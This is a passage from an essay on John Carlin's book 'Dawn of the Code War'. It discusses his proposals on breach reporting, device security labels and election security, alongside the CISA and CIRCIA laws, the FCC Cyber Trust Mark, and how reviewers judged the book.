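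Companies also keep quiet about thefts to protect their profits. Carlin told Baker about a general counsel who had calculated that his or her company would stay profitable for about five more years before the thefts destroyed it. The company planned to wait until then to complain, because the profits in the meantime were too great. Livelli says that many victims in the book care more about profits and shareholders than about helping to name hackers who will probably never go to prison. This is understandable from the company's side, because it bears the costs of reporting while much of the benefit goes to whichever company the hackers would have attacked next.

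Carlin therefore thinks the government owes victims a better deal. In his talk he said the current "carrots and sticks" were wrong and suggested two remedies without choosing between them. The government could give companies immunity from lawsuits over what they report voluntarily, or it could make some reporting compulsory. He also wanted clearer rules on what security firms may legally do on criminal forums, which they usually have to enter under false names.

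### Protection or compulsion

In 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which shields companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats, though no law can protect them from bad publicity. Carlin was still asking for better incentives four years later, so he evidently did not think the act had solved the problem.

Even that protection is now temporary. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and in September 2026 Congress extended it only until December 11 (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand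 Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies that fear lawsuits have little reason to build a reporting system around a law that may expire within weeks.

Legal requirements for companies have also come slowly. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns that arose after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, when the government still relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. The law's planned rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believed it had happened, and 24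 hours to report a ransom payment.

The rule is not yet in force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. It sent that version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many commenters on the draft wanted it to cover less and to fit better with other federal reporting rules. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

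Congress has thus accepted that voluntary reporting is not enough, at least for critical infrastructure. But the rule would still leave out many of the breaches Carlin wants reported. A breach like the one in the Ferizi case would probably seem too minor to count as substantial. Requiring companies to report breaches also does not make their systems harder to break into.

### Security by design

Carlin also hopes to see products fixed before anyone buys them. The book describes the country as playing "a massive game of digital catch-up", and Kyriakides agrees with Carlin that it must not repeat its mistakes with the next generation of technology, the "Internet of Things" (everyday objects with an internet connection). Carlin and Graff expected 20 billion such objects worldwide by 2020.

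In his talk, Carlin gave two examples of what happens when security comes last. Doctors implanted connected pacemakers before anyone realized that the signals were unencrypted, and Carlin said a 12-year-old with publicly available software could have killed someone. He also described a test hack showing that an intruder could get from a car's entertainment system into its brakes and steering, which led to the recall of 1.4 million Jeeps. Carlin mentioned no actual attack on a patient or driver, but the examples show why he wants manufacturers to weigh the risk early, since devices are much harder to fix once they are in use.

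He told Miller that there should be a minimum standard and suggested a label for it, like the energy label on a toaster. Manufacturers might adopt it voluntarily, or a law might push them to certify that their products meet the standard. He thought self-driving cars and other products with "life and death consequences" might need "a firmer hand" before they went on sale.

The United States now has such a label, at least on paper. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. It will carry a QR code leading to details such as how long the manufacturer promises security support. UL Solutions, which was in charge of developing the standards, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about its ties to China. The FCC replaced it in April 2026 with ioXt Alliance, an American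 non-profit. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the government does not plan to spend money on running the program, and the organizations that administer the label are expected to share the costs.

On October 27, 2026, the FCC asked for public comments, due by December 23, on how to put the program into effect. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now leading it, wants labels on products in 2027. The law firm Wiley describes the plan in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The security requirements and testing methods are still unsettled. Manufacturers would have to renew their certification every three years, and the FCC is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors and home security cameras, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

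The program follows Carlin's distinction between toasters and cars. It excludes motor vehicles and medical devices, which have their own federal regulators, so it would not have applied to the Jeeps or the pacemakers. Its weakness for ordinary devices is that it is voluntary, so the makers of the least secure products can ignore it. Shoppers may keep buying these products because a hijacked camera or router often harms someone other than its owner, as the computers in the GameOver Zeus botnet did. Careful manufacturers also have a reason to hesitate, because, as Wiley points out, the FCC declined to give participants a "safe harbor" from lawsuits. A company that displays the label therefore makes a public promise about security and can still be sued after a breach.

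### Elections

Carlin also made proposals on elections in his interview with Miller, shortly before the 2018 midterms. He wanted every state to have at least a backup paper ballot, so that no election depended entirely on digital systems. He also approved of treating election systems as critical infrastructure. His more unusual idea was a "dead man's switch", in which the United States would announce in advance that it would retaliate for interference and set up a way to do it. If a nonpartisan group of experts found and reported that a foreign state had hacked an election, sanctions or some other response would follow.

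Paper ballots let officials check a count that hackers may have altered, but they would not have helped with the stolen emails of 2016. Threatening a response in advance at least covers both kinds of attack. Such threats can work, as the prospect of sanctions seems to have done with China in 2015. But a real dead man's switch goes off without anyone deciding to use it, while in Carlin's version the experts' report would only "hopefully" drive a response. A foreign government could still bet that the president would choose not to act.

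## How reviewers judged the book

Most reviewers recommended *Dawn of the Code War* to people who knew little about state-backed hacking. They disagreed about how much it offered readers who already followed the subject, and some thought Carlin was too easy on the United States. Several reviewers worked in security or had served in the military, and one worked for a company that appears in the book.

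Hachette's page for the book also carries praise from the biographer Walter Isaacson and James Clapper, but these are endorsements rather than reviews. Clapper was director of national intelligence during many of the events Carlin describes, and the book draws on his opinion of the personnel breach.

### Who the book is for

*Library Journal*, a trade magazine for librarians, gave the book its warmest review. It called the book a "brilliant narrative" that would interest readers who knew the technology without putting off lay readers. It compared the book's energy to that of *All the President's Men*, about the Watergate investigation, and recommended it to anyone interested in technology or political intrigue.

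Peter Tran (2018), in *Book Review* for The Cipher Brief, gave the book three out of four "trench coats", the site's version of stars. Tran was a former Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent in charge of cyber defense at the payments company Worldpay. He thought the book gave Richard Clarke's *Cyber War*, an earlier warning by a former White House official, "a run for its money". He made no criticisms, so it is unclear why he didn't give it the top rating.

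Mark Peters, a retired Air Force officer, was less enthusiastic in the April 2020 issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He called the book "an excellent place to start" for newcomers and told readers who knew the subject that they could skip it. Later in the review, however, he suggested that experienced students put it on their backlog and said it would not be his first suggestion for a history of the field. A beginner who followed his advice might well start with another book, such as Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, which Peters prefers and which James Corcoran, reviewing it for the same journal, called "a solid entry point".

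Reviewers also disagreed about how technical the book is. Tran described it as "technical", but a reader on Goodreads complained in November 2018 that Carlin explains so little about how hacks work that they seem absurdly easy. The same reader said Carlin was wrong to write that the Chinese army hackers used hidden comments in web pages to hijack people's browsers. Such a mistake would matter to an engineer, but probably not to the company directors Carlin most wants to reach. About two thirds of nearly 700 Goodreads ratings were four or five stars, although people who choose a long book about hacking are not a random sample of readers.

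### What Carlin adds to the public record

Peters thinks the book doesn't improve much on Kaplan's, Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines* or Gordon Corera's *Cyberspies*. In his view, each of those has its own perspective, whereas Carlin deals almost entirely with how the Justice Department worked with other agencies during and after attacks.

Carlin's main subject, the investigation of attacks on the United States, is narrower than Kaplan's and also different. Kaplan's *Dark Territory* goes back to a 1984 order by President Reagan that made the National Security Agency responsible for securing computer networks. According to Kirkus Reviews, it also covers Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, and American operations against Serbia's air defenses. One Goodreads reader gave Carlin's book a single star for rehashing *Dark Territory* and Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero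 Day*. The comparison with Zetter's book is hard to accept, because her book is about Stuxnet, which another Goodreads reader says Carlin mostly skips.

Even Peters found some new material. He singles out the accounts of Iran's attack on the Sands casino company and North Korea's on Sony. He thinks Carlin shows well how hard it was to clearly identify who was behind an attack or to get the government to agree on retaliation. His favorite chapter starts with the theft of credit card data from the retailers Target and TJ Maxx, moves on to the health insurer Anthem and ends with the federal personnel files.

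Another reviewer, quoted on Book Marks, which collects review extracts, called the book "encyclopedic" and "an excellent primer" but thought people who had followed the subject might find it familiar. Carlin quotes *The New York Times* and other public reporting so often that this reviewer wished he had revealed more of what he learned "by being in the room". Usman Chohan, who worked at a Pakistani security think tank, reviewed the book for Pakistan's *Express Tribune* in *Dawn of the code war*. He also complained that Carlin relied too much on secondary sources, but thought he explained the legal difficulties well, especially in the Sony case.

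Kevin Livelli disagreed, writing in August 2019 that the book gives "a fascinating insider's view" of nearly every major attack on the United States in the previous decade. Livelli's job at Cylance gave him an interest in the book's success, and his review first appeared in the company's magazine. But he had spent ten years as an investigative journalist at *60 Minutes*, and he supported his praise with specific scenes, such as Carlin's briefing of the president on the Sony attack. His job is a better reason to discount his general enthusiasm than to doubt that those scenes are worth reading.

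How familiar the material seems also depends on the reader. Even the executives Carlin later advised had not heard of some of his division's cases. A former federal computer specialist whose agency had been attacked wrote on Goodreads that he had seen the FBI's response from the victim's side but knew none of the behind-the-scenes events the book describes.

### Why Carlin could not tell more

According to Chohan, the Justice Department had to clear the book to make sure it revealed nothing compromising. In The Cipher Brief's *The Cyber War Is Upon Us*, Carlin said he could describe Junaid Hussain in such detail because Ardit Ferizi, who supplied the stolen data, had been arrested and tried. The cases he could describe most fully were therefore probably those with court records, which reporters could read too. Where a case had produced no charges, quoting a newspaper was probably the safest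 way to mention something he could not confirm himself. The need for clearance may also explain why he hints at the Chinese government's responsibility for the personnel breach without stating it.

Peters also complains that it is difficult to work out what Carlin himself did in many of the events, a gap that secrecy explains less well. He says that the chapter on the Russian cybercriminal known as Slavik includes no action by Carlin, and that the section on the attacks against Wall Street banks describes the work of other agencies. He wanted something like *Treasury's War* (2013), in which Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official, describes that department's campaign against terrorist financing.

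Carlin could talk about his own part in events without revealing secrets, as he did at length on The Cyberlaw Podcast. The book also does some of this, and Peters gives it too little credit. Besides the Sony briefing, Livelli mentions Carlin's account of his arguments with senior officials over prosecutions.

Carlin may have stayed in the background partly by choice. He told Miller that one pressing reason he wrote the book was to praise intelligence officials for their work over several decades. He may also have had little to do with some of the cases. His division handled terrorism and espionage, whereas the Slavik case began as a bank theft investigation. Giving him a large part in that chapter might have made it less accurate.

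Other readers complained instead that there was too much of Carlin. The Goodreads reader who gave the book one star was struck by how much Carlin writes about his own integrity, including a passage about choosing government service after reading about George Washington. The two complaints are compatible, because an author can write at length about his motives and say little about what he did.

The reviewer quoted on Book Marks also noticed that Carlin seems to shift attention from the U.S. attorneys in the field to Justice Department officials in Washington. The criticism is reasonable, since Carlin was one of those officials and the case against the Chinese army officers owed much to prosecutors in Pittsburgh.

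### Alarm and urgency

Kirkus Reviews, which reviewed the book before the November 2018 midterm elections, called it "smart if sometimes seemingly overwrought". It also described the book as "urgent" and "dire", and warned that anyone alarmed by Russia's interference in 2016 would likely be more alarmed after reading it. The publisher's page quotes this warning but leaves out "overwrought".

Kirkus does not say which passages it finds overwrought, though the claim that 2016 was a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is an obvious candidate. It does mention an indignant passage in which Carlin imagines the Chinese army driving up to a Boeing plant and loading trucks with boxes of plans, and says the American response would have been swift. Carlin has a fair point about how differently governments treat online theft, but he exaggerates the similarity, because Boeing still had its plans after the hackers copied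 them.

Peters, on the other hand, says the text "fails to convey any sense of urgency or immediacy" that Carlin feels from his own experience. He also thinks the conclusion mentions the Code War only in passing and that its recommendations, such as more training, have little connection to the earlier chapters. Kirkus seems to be describing Carlin's warnings to the country, while Peters seems to be looking for the feelings of someone who was there. A book can have too many warnings and too little of that feeling, particularly if its author has to leave out much of what he saw.

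Timing may also have affected the reviews. Kirkus reviewed the book shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, when it was not yet known whether Russia would interfere again, while Peters's review appeared almost a year and a half after the elections.

Reviewers also varied in how much they enjoyed the writing. Livelli found it "engrossing" and liked the metaphors, such as FBI Director James Comey's comparison of Chinese hackers to "drunken burglars" who make a lot of noise. Peters was more or less "mildly entertained" and said the book reads quickly for its length, despite some jumps in chronology. Several Goodreads readers thought it was too long, and one suggested that the epilogue could stand on its own.

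### Whether the argument persuades

Eleni Kyriakides reviewed the book in January 2019 for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research center that campaigns for privacy and civil liberties. She accepts Carlin's call to action and regards naming and prosecuting hackers as "necessary" but "not sufficient", which is close to his own position. She does not mention American surveillance, which is surprising in a review published by EPIC.

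Livelli, too, thinks Carlin "argues convincingly" for combining prosecution with other measures, and says Carlin has "succeeded mightily" in getting the government to make attacks public. But Livelli recognizes that this success is limited, and writes that only time will tell whether the United States will manage to chase the hackers away.

Mara Hvistendahl, in *The Wall Street Journal*, was less convinced, mainly because of what hackers might learn from a published indictment. Book Marks classifies her review as "Mixed".

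Chohan made the most fundamental objection, that Carlin tells a "Captain America" story in which the United States only fights online crime and never commits it. Carlin wants to name and shame foreign hackers but, Chohan writes, is silent about the Americans who deserve the same treatment. Chohan also objects to how the book treats Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed the extent of the National Security Agency's surveillance. Several Goodreads readers made similar criticisms, including some who otherwise liked the book.

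Carlin has a partial answer in his distinction between spying on governments and stealing from companies to help their competitors. If one accepts that distinction, it would cover much of what Snowden revealed, but not Stuxnet, which was sabotage. Carlin condemns Iran for wrecking a casino company's computers, so he ought to say more about an attack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, even if he could not discuss who was behind it. But Chohan weakens his own case by suggesting, without offering a measure, that the world's worst offender could hardly be in Tehran "by any measure". His point that hackers can change their names is also minor, since a new name does not undo the public accusation against the state that employs them.

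Readers on Goodreads disagreed about whether Carlin was partisan. One called the book partisan because Carlin criticizes President Trump for using an insecure phone but does not mention Hillary Clinton's private email server. Another thought he was too gentle with Republican leaders, and a third found him impartial. The professional reviews give some support to the third reader. Peters says the book describes how the Obama administration abandoned a cybersecurity initiative of President Bush's that it could have built on. Kirkus quotes Carlin saying that Obama's officials were "still trying to make sense" of which agency was responsible for what.

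### Later use of the book

Besides Peters's review, Edwin Urie reviewed the book in the *Journal of Strategic Security* in October 2019. Few later uses in research or policy are easy to trace, although legal scholars who write about indictments would have good reason to cite it.

Discussion of Carlin's argument is easier to find than discussion of his book. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) article on charging foreign hackers presents him as a leading defender of the practice, in contrast to critics who say it has failed to deter China. The article refers to his writing on the subject but does not name the book in that passage.

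Any effect the book had on policy would be hard to separate from Carlin's own work in government. He helped create the policy before writing about it, and in January 2021 he returned to the Justice Department, first as acting deputy attorney general and then, until September 2022, as a senior aide to Lisa Monaco, who held the post permanently. If the department followed his advice in those years, the advice could have come from him directly rather than from the book.
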